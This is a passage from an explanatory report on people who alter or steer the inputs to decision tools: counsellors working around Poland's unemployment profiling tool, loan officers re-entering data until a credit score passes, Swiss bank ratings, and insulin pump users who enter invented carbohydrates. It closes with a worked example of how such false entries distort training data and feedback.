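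The low number of overrides doesn't show that counsellors trusted the tool. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that staff were critical of the tool but reluctant to overrule it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) attributes the way staff oversaw the tool to the policy, their organisation, their professional role and the technology, as well as to the human tendency to rely too much on computers.

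### Answers that didn't fit the list

Counsellors used far more discretion when they filled in the questionnaire, and the software kept no record of it. One question was what made it difficult for the person to find work. The more than 20 possible answers included poor health, lack of experience and "too much competition", but not homelessness or a criminal record, which people had mentioned when the ministry tested the questionnaire in 2013. There was no "other" box, probably because the software couldn't have scored it.

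In the 2019 survey, 61% of counsellors said that in at least half of their interviews they heard answers that weren't on the list.

The list of answers had no accurate description of a homeless person's situation. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if employers didn't want to hire someone without an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was personal hygiene. Staff at another job centre looked for a related difficulty on the list, such as poor health or not being convinced of the need to work. Being unconvinced of the need to work earned 8 points, the maximum for any answer, so choosing it could move a homeless person much closer to the third profile.

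Conditional answers caused similar trouble. Another question was about what people could do to improve their chances of finding work, and the possible answers included moving house, going abroad and commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. Many people would do these things only if the job paid well enough, so the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as a yes. People couldn't see the list, so they might also fail to mention something they would gladly have agreed to. An experienced counsellor said this question needed a lot of explanation, and that "here we need to steer" the conversation.

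Counsellors differed in how much they helped. In the 2019 survey, 82% said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews. Some left out questions if they thought they already knew the answer. For example, a counsellor might assume that someone who had turned down several jobs wasn't motivated, although the person might have had good reasons for refusing or their circumstances might have changed since.

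Interviews were also very short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of them took four minutes or less. That leaves at most 15 seconds to ask each of the counsellor's 16 questions and choose an answer, so counsellors can't have asked all of them properly.

The people the researchers interviewed couldn't correct mistakes, because they couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal the result. One unemployed person said the counsellor had started asking questions without any explanation. Afterwards, this person didn't know which profile they were in, or even that there were three.

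### Choosing answers to reach a profile

Most of this isn't falsification. A counsellor who ticks "too much competition" for a homeless person knows the answer is inaccurate, but is choosing the closest option available and isn't necessarily trying to change the score. Staff at the Dutch university hospital did much the same when they picked the nearest diagnosis on a menu. A counsellor who treats "I'd move if the pay was good" as a yes is making a judgement that another honest counsellor might make differently.

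An answer becomes a false input if the counsellor knows it is untrue and enters it to get a particular profile. Suppose a man wants a training course and has 62 points, 8 of them because he couldn't say when he could start work. The counsellor could change the profile openly, write a justification and attract the ministry's attention. Or they could go back and tick "immediately", which would lower his score to 54 and put him in the second profile. The software would show no warning, and the case would appear in the ministry's statistics as another in which the counsellor agreed with the tool.

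Later research shows that something like this did happen. In their 2022 article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe "invisible discretionary practices of working around" the tool without openly correcting it. Counsellors sometimes influenced the result through the answers they entered. This is good evidence that they steered people towards particular profiles, but a counsellor can do so without lying. They can choose the reading of an ambiguous answer that gives the right number of points, or keep rephrasing a question until the person says something suitable. It is harder to tell a generous interpretation from a lie here than in Wisconsin, where staff talked openly about editing the scores.

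GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. That sounds well-meaning, but it could mean either that staff openly overrode the tool's result or that they entered answers to get the result they wanted. Some unemployed people also tried to manipulate the tool themselves, so a counsellor might have entered a false answer in good faith.

Steering could also reduce people's access to help. Following their own rule, staff at one job centre made sure that homeless people went into the third profile, which gave almost no access to programmes, whatever the tool's score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska don't specify whether staff chose answers that would produce this profile or changed the profile afterwards.

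They may have meant well. People in the second profile could lose their registration, and the health insurance that came with it, if they didn't cooperate with the job centre. A homeless person who can't reliably get to appointments might be safer in the third profile. But the rule didn't distinguish between someone who couldn't work and someone who only needed an address, and there is no sign that the people it affected had any say in it.

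Counsellors also had something to gain from putting people in the third profile, because they saw them as rarely as twice a year, while they saw some people in the second as often as once a week. A counsellor, apparently at the same job centre, considered it "a big plus" that "I don't have to take care of them", because it left more time for people who could be helped. Staff there believed that most people in the third profile had registered only for the insurance and didn't want a job. When a counsellor with hundreds of clients decides that one of them is beyond help, it is difficult, perhaps even for the counsellor, to tell whether the reason is concern for the client or a wish to save time.

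The official rules allowed a different kind of favouritism, which required no false data. Job centres could offer some of the second profile's programmes to people in the first if there was a good reason. A manager told the researchers that staff should use this exception for motivated clients who were almost certain to complete a course, and compared it to picking raisins. These clients improved the job centre's results, which earned it extra money for staff bonuses. As a result, the programmes went to people who were probably going to find work anyway.

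### How the tool was abolished

The ministry had kept the questions and points secret, partly to prevent gaming. An online newspaper published a leaked copy of the questionnaire in 2014, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked for the scoring rules the following year. The ministry refused, and Panoptykon sued. In April 2016 an administrative court decided that the rules were public information.

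Panoptykon also persuaded Poland's human rights commissioner to challenge the tool before the Constitutional Tribunal. According to the Tribunal's summary of the complaint, a person's profile could shut them out of a programme that their job centre offered, and the law gave them no adequate way to contest the decision. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that the system was unconstitutional, mainly on the procedural ground that a ministerial regulation set out what personal data job centres could use for profiling, which only an act of parliament could do.

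Parliament could perhaps have fixed this by moving the list of data into the act, but by then the tool had few defenders. The Supreme Audit Office found it discriminatory to exclude people in the third profile from most programmes. Flaszyńska (2020) writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that profiling was supposed to match people with the right help but had become a routine exercise, and that job centre staff were among its critics. The government abolished it in June 2019.

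## Loan officers who re-enter data until a credit score passes

The software in Polish job centres did not record how counsellors arrived at their answers, so nobody could check whether they had steered people into the right profile. A large European bank recorded how its loan officers arrived at their final entries, and it knew which borrowers later failed to repay. The officers earned more if they made more loans, so this is at best a mixed case of well-meaning falsification. But it tests whether people who change a model's inputs know better than the model, using far more cases than Boston's 34 CT scans.

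### How the bank scored borrowers

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans that the bank received between May 2008 and June 2010. For each applicant, the bank added up five scores: one from an outside credit agency, one for traits such as age and sex, one for the applicant's account at the bank, one for any existing loan there, and a *financial score* for income, expenses, assets and debts. It turned the total into an estimated chance of default:

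chance of default = 1 / (1 + exp(α + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅))

Here s₁ to s₅ are the five scores, α is a constant and "exp" is the exponential function. A higher score means a lower chance of default. The bank calibrated these estimates to its past defaults, which makes this a trained model. The bank then sorted applicants into 24 ratings, from 1 (safest) to 24 (riskiest).

Until the end of 2008, the cut-off was a rating of 14. On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened it to 11 because its managers were worried about the economy. An applicant rated 12 could no longer get a loan.

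An application went through these steps:

- The officer typed in the applicant's details and asked for a rating.
- If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the software rejected the application. The officer couldn't override this, or add anything in the applicant's favour that the model didn't ask about.
- The officer could, however, change an entry and ask for a new rating. Berg and colleagues call each request a *scoring trial*. One application went through 69 of them.
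- If the bank made the loan, the officer filed documents such as a salary certificate, and the bank later checked a random sample of these files.

The bank's official systems kept only the last trial. One risk management system archived every trial, but the officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it.

### What the archive showed

Berg and colleagues give the example of a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000 on 4 May 2009:

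| Time | Monthly income | Debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 p.m. | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:14:28 p.m. | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:15:00 p.m. | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it |
| 4:15:31 p.m. | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:16:23 p.m. | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer accepts it |

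It is hard to think of an honest reason for the debts to go from €10,000 to €19,000 and back again in 83 seconds.

Most cases are less obvious. Officers ran 442,255 trials in total, or 1.83 per application, and even applicants with the best possible rating averaged almost 1.5. Rescoring isn't suspicious in itself, since people mistype figures or find out more about a customer. But officers did it much more when the first rating fell just short of the cut-off, and the pattern moved when the cut-off did:

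| First rating | Average trials in 2008 (cut-off 14) | Average trials in 2009–2010 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

Officers ran around 30% more trials when the first rating was a fail, after adjustment for differences between customers, loans and officers. They also ran more trials for larger loans, which earned them larger fees. They ran fewer for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account history that officers couldn't change.

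About 35,000 applications failed on the first trial, and roughly 5,600 of these (16%) had passed by the last. The improvement came almost entirely from the financial score, the part that depends on what the officer types in. Among applications that had failed at first, that score rose by an average of 0.188, which lowers the odds of default by about 17% under the bank's formula.

None of this proves that the new entries were false. An officer has good reason to look for mistakes when a customer has just been turned down, and much less reason when the customer has passed. So honest officers could also produce a jump in trials at the cut-off.

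### Whether the officers were right

Berg and colleagues used later defaults to distinguish honest corrections from manipulation. If officers had mostly been correcting mistakes, loans with many trials should have done about as well as other loans with the same final rating. Right at the cut-off, they did worse:

| Final rating | Defaulted within a year, one or two trials | Defaulted within a year, three or more trials |
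|---|---|---|
| 14, in 2008 (the cut-off) | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 11, in 2009–2010 (the cut-off) | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| 11, in 2008 (not the cut-off) | 4.7% | 5.8% |

The gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. The other two gaps may understate the effect of manipulation. An officer needs only two trials to change a figure, so some of the loans in the middle column could also have passed because of false data.

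Other details support the same conclusion. Loans defaulted more often if the officer had rushed through the trials, or if debts or expenses had shrunk between the first trial and the last. Increases in income or assets weren't linked to more defaults. An officer has to document extra income, but can lower the debt total by leaving a debt out.

These comparisons show that the final ratings were too favourable. They don't fully settle whether the officers knew better than the model, because an officer could exaggerate and still be right that a customer was safer than the first rating implied. The officers would have improved on the model if the customers they moved to a passing rating defaulted less often than other people with the same failing first rating.

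After January 2009 the bank made no loans to people whose final rating was 12 or 13, so there is no direct comparison. In 2008, when they could still borrow openly, between 5% and 8% of them defaulted. As the economy worsened, defaults rose by about two thirds among customers rated 11 who had only one or two trials. If the same happened to people rated 12 or 13, around 9% to 13% of them would have defaulted. The 10.1% default rate for heavily rescored loans falls within that range. Berg and colleagues also tested this more directly and found that the first rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not improve the prediction, so on average the officers' changes contained no useful information about who would repay.

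An officer might not have noticed, because even in the worst group in the table, almost 88% of borrowers got through the first year without defaulting. Someone who changed the figures for a customer they trusted would usually have found that trust justified. Once a loan was made, the bank also handed it to another department, and the officer was no longer responsible for how it turned out.

An officer might care about more than default. A customer may badly need the money, and the officer could think a 10% risk of default is worth taking, especially when the bank had accepted similar customers a few weeks earlier. Default rates can't resolve that disagreement about where the cut-off should be. But hiding a customer's existing debts to get them another loan is a doubtful way to help them.

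### Subjective answers at Swiss banks

At six Swiss banks that lend to small businesses, loan officers could influence a firm's rating without changing any financial figures. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, analysed 10,568 of these ratings, which run from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). The model first calculates a score between 0 and 1, mainly from the firm's accounts and repayment history. The officer then answers seven questions about matters such as management quality, choosing between options like "below average", "average" and "above average". These answers can change the rating only if the firm's score is above about 0.75. An officer who still disagrees can openly override the rating and state the reasons.

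About 77% of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay didn't depend on how much the bank lent. Loan officers proposed higher ratings in these cases, by the equivalent of one extra notch for every fifth client. If they had simply been reporting what they believed, it shouldn't have mattered who would read it. They seem to have expected the credit officer to mark them down and allowed for it. (The evidence is weaker within the one bank that had plenty of ratings of both kinds. There the difference was about half as large after adjustment for officers' experience, and could have been chance.)

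For firms with strong scores, loan officers raised ratings mostly through the seven answers and hardly at all through overrides. This made sense for them, because credit officers reversed about one in six overrides but rarely corrected a rating that the answers had pushed up. Experienced loan officers relied more on the answers, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides. Few of these answers would count as plainly false, because it is hard to prove that a firm's management is only average, but some officers clearly chose them with the rating in mind.

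Unlike the officers at the large European bank, the Swiss ones seemed to have relevant information that wasn't in the model. Brown and colleagues had default data from two of the banks, covering 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults. Among firms with weak scores whose ratings didn't need approval, 12.5% defaulted within a year. Firms that the loan officer had moved up one notch were about 4 percentage points less likely to default than firms with similar scores that the officer had left alone. The results were similar when a credit officer had to approve the rating, but the credit officers' own corrections had no detectable relation to default.

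However, the seven answers don't count for firms with weak scores, so an officer could raise those firms' ratings only by openly overriding the model. The clearest evidence that loan officers knew better than the model therefore comes from cases in which they left the inputs unchanged and gave their reasons for overriding it.

*Information or Insurance?* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper on nine Swiss banks, is less flattering to loan officers. It looked at what they did when new figures changed a firm's calculated rating. Suppose a bakery has a bad year and its rating is about to drop from 5 to 4. The officer, who called its management "average" last year, might now call it "above average" and keep the bakery at 5. Officers reversed about one in five of these rating changes, and their adjustments had limited power to predict how the loans would perform. The two papers'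 findings may be consistent if officers can tell which firms are basically sound, but not whether a particular year's figures will last.

### Belief and pay

Officers at the large European bank could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary. They received a fee for each loan and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. The bank ranked them against each other at least once a week. When it tightened the cut-off, it left their sales targets unchanged, although far fewer customers now qualified.

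Berg, Puri and Rocholl's *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of the research, found that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. Customers don't become more creditworthy at the end of the year, so this is good evidence that pay and targets influenced the manipulation. Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity.

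Belief may still have played a part. An officer might alter figures only for customers they trust, and only when they are behind on their target. All the officers worked under the same kind of pay scheme, so the data can't show how many would have changed entries without it, and bank records don't show what officers really thought of their customers.

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines the effect of pay through a controlled experiment in which a bank began paying some loan officers according to how much they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no different on paper. The bank's model also stopped predicting who would default. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked warning signs that the standard data didn't capture. Overlooking warning signs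 is different from entering false data, but the experiment shows that pay alone can change how carefully officers judge their clients.

Pay doesn't explain all of the Swiss officers' behavior. They were as likely to cancel an improvement in a client's rating as a decline, and an officer who wants to lend more has little reason to mark down a firm that is doing better. They also smoothed ratings more when a change would have had a larger effect on interest rates. Brown and colleagues interpret this as a kind of insurance against sudden changes in what clients pay. Some clients benefited, but others paid more than their new figures justified, so the practice was well-meaning at most as an attempt to keep interest rates steady.

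### More recent evidence

The data in these studies of European banks end in 2013, and newer research on people who work with algorithms is only indirectly relevant to altered inputs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that relatively few studies have examined such tools in real institutions. It cites research at a large city police department and a criminal court, where professionals strongly resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools took hold, professionals tended to shift their discretion to less visible parts of the work. Data entry could easily be one of those parts, as it was in Poland's job centres.

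Recent work suggests the European bank's officers weren't unusual in overrating their own judgement. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Those judges disagreed openly, so researchers could identify the decisions and count the mistakes. Researchers could do the same at the bank only because one system had kept the trials that the others deleted.

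## Insulin pumps and invented carbohydrates

Someone who reports an invented snack to their own insulin pump is both the user and the patient, and the effects start within hours. The loan officers at the large European bank, by contrast, changed figures about other people and lost nothing if those people later defaulted. The false snack entry doesn't cheat an insurer or push anyone down a waiting list, but it can affect someone other than the person who enters it. Parents may make the entries for a young child, and a pregnant woman's blood sugar also affects her baby.

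People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Over years, too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much can cause seizures or unconsciousness within hours, so a false report of food can be dangerous.

### How a false meal changes the dose

An automated insulin pump uses a sensor under the skin to measure glucose and an algorithm to calculate how much insulin to give. Between meals, it needs little input from the user. The Omnipod 5 pump adjusts its insulin every five minutes, and CamAPS FX, an app that controls several makes of pump, does so every 8 to 12 minutes.

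Meals are harder because insulin from a pump takes 90 to 180 minutes to reach its full effect. If the pump waited for the sensor to detect a meal, the insulin would act too late. The wearer therefore reports how much carbohydrate they are about to eat, and the pump uses their personal ratio of carbohydrate to insulin to calculate a dose. This calculation is a fixed rule, although other parts of the algorithm often adapt to the wearer.

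The pump can correct high glucose between meals, but only cautiously. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2024) explains that Medtronic's MiniMed 780G first predicts whether a correction would take glucose below 79 mg/dL in the next two hours. The wearer can request a correction without reporting any food, but the pump may not give one.

Entering a false meal gets around this caution. The pump gives insulin to cover the carbohydrates, but the wearer hasn't eaten them, so the insulin lowers the glucose that is already there. The manufacturer doesn't recommend this. In other systems, the false entry raises the algorithm's glucose forecast, and the pump gives more insulin to bring the forecast down. A German woman who does this told researchers, "The Loop thinks I still have carbohydrates [on board], but there aren't any."

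The wearer may be right that the pump is giving too little insulin, but may also be impatient. An hour after a dose, glucose can still be high even though the body already has enough insulin to bring it down. A pump normally accounts for that insulin when it calculates a correction. If the wearer invents a meal instead, they may end up with too much insulin, and the pump can only reduce what it gives next. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* (2020) warns that these systems can't make up for an excessive dose caused by overestimating carbohydrates.

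### More carbohydrates reported than eaten

Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Does minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, followed 29 people aged 5 to 22 at a Turkish hospital for six months after they started using the pump. The researchers wanted to know whether automation would lead them to eat more fat. At each stage, the young people or their parents weighed and wrote down everything they ate for three days, and two dietitians checked the diaries. The researchers also compared the diaries with the carbohydrates reported to the pump:

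| Stage | Reported to the pump (g a day) | Recorded in the diary (g a day) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automatic mode | 119.2 | 187.4 | 0.361 |
| Three months | 220.9 | 184.7 | 0.036 |
| Six months | 230.1 | 184.3 | 0.011 |

At three months, users were entering 20% more carbohydrate into their pumps than they recorded in their food diaries, and at six months 25% more. Atik-Altinok and colleagues speculate that some users entered food they hadn't eaten to bring down high glucose after forgetting or skipping an entry. Entering a forgotten meal late would only bring the pump's total back up to the diary's, so to exceed it, users must have entered more carbohydrate than they had missed or invented other meals as well.

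Atik-Altinok and colleagues call the two baseline amounts "similar", although they differ by 68 g, much more than at either later stage. They also report a p-value of 0.361, but with their averages and standard deviations for 29 people, it would be below 0.01 even on the most favourable assumptions. Either one of the figures is wrong or the comparison included only a handful of users. It is therefore unclear whether users reported their food accurately before the pump became automatic.

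The diaries may also understate users' usual intake, since people often forget snacks or eat less when they have to write everything down. The median of about 1,500 calories a day seems low for a group with an average age of nearly 13. If users ate 20% to 25% more than they recorded, their pump entries could have been accurate. Some may also have overestimated their meals by mistake. The researchers didn't ask users whether they had invented any entries, so the gap is only indirect evidence that they did.

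There is even less evidence that entering invented carbohydrates harmed them. Atik-Altinok and colleagues suggest that "tricking the system" may be making glucose control worse. They base this on a correlation at six months, when people who ate more of their energy as carbohydrates spent less time with low glucose. But that correlation doesn't involve how many carbohydrates people invented. Over the six months, users' median time in the recommended glucose range rose slightly, from 79% to 81%.

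### Needs the pump can't measure

Many women with diabetes need different amounts of insulin at different points in their menstrual cycle, but the algorithms don't take the cycle into account. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* (Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with 12 women who used open-source systems, which people with diabetes had developed by linking existing pumps and sensors to an app. All 12 had noticed changes in their glucose and insulin needs, and 10 regularly changed their settings as a result. Some needed up to 35% more insulin after ovulation. One said the first couple of weeks of her cycle were "so nice" and the last half was "kind of a disaster zone".

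The women in these interviews had good reason to think the model was wrong, because they had relevant information it didn't use. An algorithm that only has glucose readings can respond once they start to rise, but it can't prepare for a change the wearer expects next week.

Nine of the 12 women used the official features that temporarily make all the settings stronger or weaker. Only two entered what they called "fake carbs", and they did so in addition to these features, if necessary. One had found that changing her whole profile didn't work, so she raised her background insulin and added fake carbs if that wasn't enough. She could override the system openly, but for her this wasn't precise or strong enough.

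Another woman put false data in her app to record information it had no place for, not to change her dose. She didn't need the field for when she had last replaced her insulin, so she used it to mark the first day of her period. This let her see her cycle next to her glucose readings.

Seven of the women wanted to set different doses for each phase, and six wanted software that would recognise their own pattern. The software would have to be personal, because some women needed less insulin at times when others needed more. One woman pointed out that teenagers, breastfeeding mothers and women near menopause often have irregular cycles, so automatic changes could come at the wrong time.

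Mewes and colleagues recruited participants through social media groups for users of these systems. These users are unusually willing to experiment, so the interviews can't show how common it is for ordinary pump users to enter invented carbohydrates.

### Doctors who recommend it

Some specialists advise pregnant women with diabetes to enter false carbohydrates. These women need to keep their glucose unusually low, and most pumps don't aim low enough. An Italian expert statement, *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* (Resi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), gives a fasting goal of 70 to 95 mg/dL, whereas the lowest target on the MiniMed 780G is 100. That pump also reduces the dose for a meal if it predicts low glucose later, and the wearer can't switch this off. Resi and colleagues suggest overstating the carbohydrates in a meal to get around the reduction. They also list invented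 carbohydrates as an option for high overnight glucose on four of the five systems they discuss. They acknowledge that such strategies rest largely on clinical experience, not trials.

In CRISTAL, a trial of the MiniMed 780G in pregnancy, researchers similarly recommended that women enter more carbohydrates than they were eating, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* (Chillakanti, Young and colleagues, 2024). Women on the pump had better glucose control at night and less time with low glucose than those on standard treatment, but the trial missed its main goal of improving control over the whole day. It had no group using the same pump with accurate entries, so it can't show whether entering extra carbohydrates helped.

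Chillakanti and colleagues list the MiniMed 780G among the pumps that don't let the wearer override a meal dose. On such a pump, a false entry is understandable if the dose is too small. The Omnipod 5 does allow an override, but clinicians still told one user that when her glucose was high, she should report food she hadn't eaten. It isn't clear why they preferred this to an open override.

These women had specialists watching their glucose closely, and their doctors knew about the false entries. A teenager who secretly enters snacks they didn't eat has neither protection.

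### Asking openly for more or less insulin

CamAPS FX has two features that let the wearer adjust its dosing without entering false data. *Boost* makes the algorithm assume that the wearer needs about 35% more insulin than usual. *Ease-off* raises the glucose target and makes the algorithm assume that insulin is having a stronger effect, so it gives less. The developers suggest Boost for times such as illness or certain parts of the menstrual cycle, and Ease-off for exercise.

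Boost should be safer than a false meal because it doesn't give a whole meal's insulin at the start, and the algorithm keeps checking the sensor and can cut back the insulin if glucose falls. The wearer also doesn't have to invent a reason, whereas counsellors in Polish job centres had to type a justification for each override.

Royston, Boughton and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off*, analysed how 51 adults used the features in two trials. Each person spent eight weeks on a standard insulin and eight on a faster one, without knowing which was which. These ranges cover the results for all four insulins:

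| | Boost | Ease-off |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | 1.7 to 2.9 times a week | 1.9 to 2.7 times a week |
| Typical duration | 60 to 75 minutes | 69 to 93 minutes |
| Average glucose at the start | 218 to 243 mg/dL | 106 to 113 mg/dL |
| Average change after two hours | Down 43 to 66 mg/dL | Up 40 to 48 mg/dL |

Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose during the trials, and participants spent almost no time below 70 mg/dL while Boost was on. Low glucose was more common with Ease-off on than at other times, probably because people used it when they expected their glucose to drop.

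These results are reassuring about safety, but they don't show how well the features work. The trials compared types of insulin and didn't test Boost against going without it. People turned Boost on when their glucose was very high, and the pump would have given more insulin then anyway, so some of the fall in glucose would have happened without Boost. Royston and colleagues also didn't look at whether people who had Boost entered fewer invented meals.

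*Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (2024) describes interviews with people who used a version of the system that needs no meal reports. All of them found the two features helpful. One liked "just pressing a button to make the algorithm more or less aggressive", and another wanted clearer guidance on how long to leave the features on. Resi and colleagues advise pregnant women on CamAPS FX to use Boost or openly request an extra dose rather than rely on invented carbohydrates after meals.

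Most of the other pumps make it easier to ask for less insulin than for more. The MiniMed 780G, the Omnipod 5 and Tandem pumps running the Control-IQ algorithm all have an exercise setting that temporarily raises the glucose target, but none has a close equivalent of Boost. This caution is reasonable, because too much insulin is more immediately dangerous than too little. But it means that a wearer who expects to need more insulin for a few hours has fewer honest ways to tell the pump.

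### What a false meal does to a pump that adapts

An invented meal may also affect how the pump behaves later, because some algorithms adjust themselves to the wearer's history. (This is separate from what happens if developers train a new model on many users' records.) The effect depends on what the algorithm uses from that history. No published study seems to have measured it, so the last column here is an inference from how each system works:

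| System | What it adapts to | Likely later effect of repeated false meals |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Insulin needs over the previous 5 to 7 days | More insulin |
| Omnipod 5 | Total insulin given, mainly over the last 12 to 15 days | More background insulin |
| CamAPS FX | How strongly insulin and carbohydrates affect the wearer, and how long insulin lasts | Possibly less insulin for real meals |
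| Control-IQ | Little, since it mainly uses settings programmed in advance | Little |
| Loop (open-source) | Recent differences between forecast and actual glucose | Little after the first few hours |

The Omnipod 5 is the simplest example. *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports* (2026), a German and Austrian guideline, explains that the pump recalculates its background rate each time the wearer replaces the disposable Pod. The calculation uses a weighted average of past insulin, including meal doses. Insulin given for an invented snack counts towards that average, so the pump may give more background insulin over the following days.

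If the wearer needs more insulin, the invented snack could move the model in the right direction, unlike a false credit application. The extra insulin would have the same effect on the average if the wearer had requested it openly, so the false reason for the dose does little additional damage to the adaptation. The effect may also be smaller than it looks, because the pump often gives less background insulin after a large meal dose, and only the net increase changes the average.

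A temporary need is more of a problem. A woman who needs more insulin for the two weeks before her period could start her next cycle with an average made up mostly of high-dose days, just as her needs fall. A pump can also lag behind a change in need without any false entries. In *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* (2026), a pump user who had moved to a more active job said the pump "just drove me down no matter what I did", because it was still dosing for a less active life. Insulin needs drop sharply after birth, so clinicians reset the pumps of the two women on the Omnipod 5 in Chillakanti's series when the women gave birth.

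With CamAPS FX, a false meal entry could matter more than the extra insulin it triggers. According to *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* (2024), the algorithm adjusts its estimates of the wearer's insulin sensitivity and of how much of the carbohydrate they eat reaches the blood. If someone reports a meal and eats nothing, their glucose rises less than the algorithm predicts. The algorithm could then start to underestimate the effect of carbohydrates, or overestimate the effect of insulin, and give too little insulin for the next real meal. The wearer might respond by inventing more carbohydrates. An honest request for extra insulin wouldn't cause this error, because the algorithm would have a correct record of both the insulin and the food.

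### A trial in Athens

Researchers at a children's hospital in Athens are testing whether invented carbohydrates improve glucose control. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System* describes a plan to recruit 40 people aged 7 to 18 who use the MiniMed 780G and already invent carbohydrates regularly. Half will continue for two weeks and then stop for two weeks, and the others will do the reverse. The algorithm will have two weeks to adapt before each period, so that its response to earlier false meals doesn't distort the comparison. The main outcome is the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

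*Fake-carb entries with the MiniMed 780G in children and adolescents* is the listing for a trial whose researchers expect to find no benefit from the fake entries. They say clinical evidence already suggests this, but they also call their trial the first structured evaluation of the practice, so that evidence can't be very strong. No results appear to be available yet, and the listing, last reviewed in June 2026, still described who should consider taking part.

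The trial's results may not fully settle the question. The researchers will first adjust everyone's pump to its strongest target and insulin timing settings. If some of these children had been entering snacks they hadn't eaten because their settings were too weak, they may no longer need to, and the trial could find no benefit from a practice that had been helping them. The trial also excludes anyone with a recent episode of severe low glucose, which could leave out the children whom false entries had harmed most.

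The participants will log every invented entry, with its time, amount and reason. This would let the researchers separate false meals from real ones, which Atik-Altinok and colleagues couldn't do by comparing daily totals.

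## What false inputs do to training data and feedback

When an insulin pump adapts to its wearer's invented meals, only that wearer gets the wrong dose later. But if developers train a model on the records of thousands of people, a false entry about one person can change decisions about strangers. It can damage the records in three ways:

- It makes a feature false. The record describes a patient as having a symptom that the patient doesn't have.
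- It can change the label. If the false entry gets the patient help and the help works, the record shows someone with the symptom who did well.
- It makes the feedback data false, because the log shows agreement where there was none.

Nobody appears to have traced false entries from a real workplace into a retrained model. The evidence comes instead from studies of unreliable records, mathematical theories and a few recent experiments, so this section starts with an invented example.

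### A thousand patients

A hypothetical hospital sends nurses to visit some patients after they go home. Staff record on a form whether each patient is breathless, and breathless patients get visits. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are breathless, and half of them return to hospital within a month. Of the other 800, 10% return. The form has no question about whether the patient has anyone at home to look after them. Eighty of those 800 have nobody, and half of the 80 return within a month.

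Some staff think these 80 people need visits, so they tick "breathless" for them. Other staff, equally well-meaning, can't tell who is at risk and tick the box for 80 of the 800 more or less at random. Suppose for now that the visits don't affect whether anyone returns to hospital:

| What staff enter | Returned, "breathless" ticked | Returned, not ticked |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
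| False ticks for exactly the 80 with nobody at home | 140 of 280 (50%) | 40 of 720 (5.6%) |
| False ticks for 80 people at random | 108 of 280 (38.6%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |

If the staff pick exactly the right people, the false entries seem to make the form work better. The odds of returning are 9 times as high for patients with a tick as for those without one when entries are honest, and 17 times as high when the false entries are included. A developer who retrains a model on these records would give breathlessness more weight and report better accuracy.

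The hospital would also lose its best chance of finding out what the form is missing. In the accurate records, 80 patients without the symptom came back, and a developer who looked into it might discover that half of them had nobody at home. The false records put those people in the breathless group, where they don't look unusual because they return at the same rate as everyone else.

If the staff tick at random, the odds ratio falls from 9 to 5.7. Breathlessness is just as dangerous as before, but the tick is a less reliable sign of it, so a retrained model would give the tick less weight.

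### When the help works

Now suppose that visits halve the number of patients who return:

| What staff enter | Returned, "breathless" ticked | Returned, not ticked | All who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 50 of 200 (25%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 130 |
| False ticks for exactly the 80 with nobody at home | 70 of 280 (25%) | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 110 |
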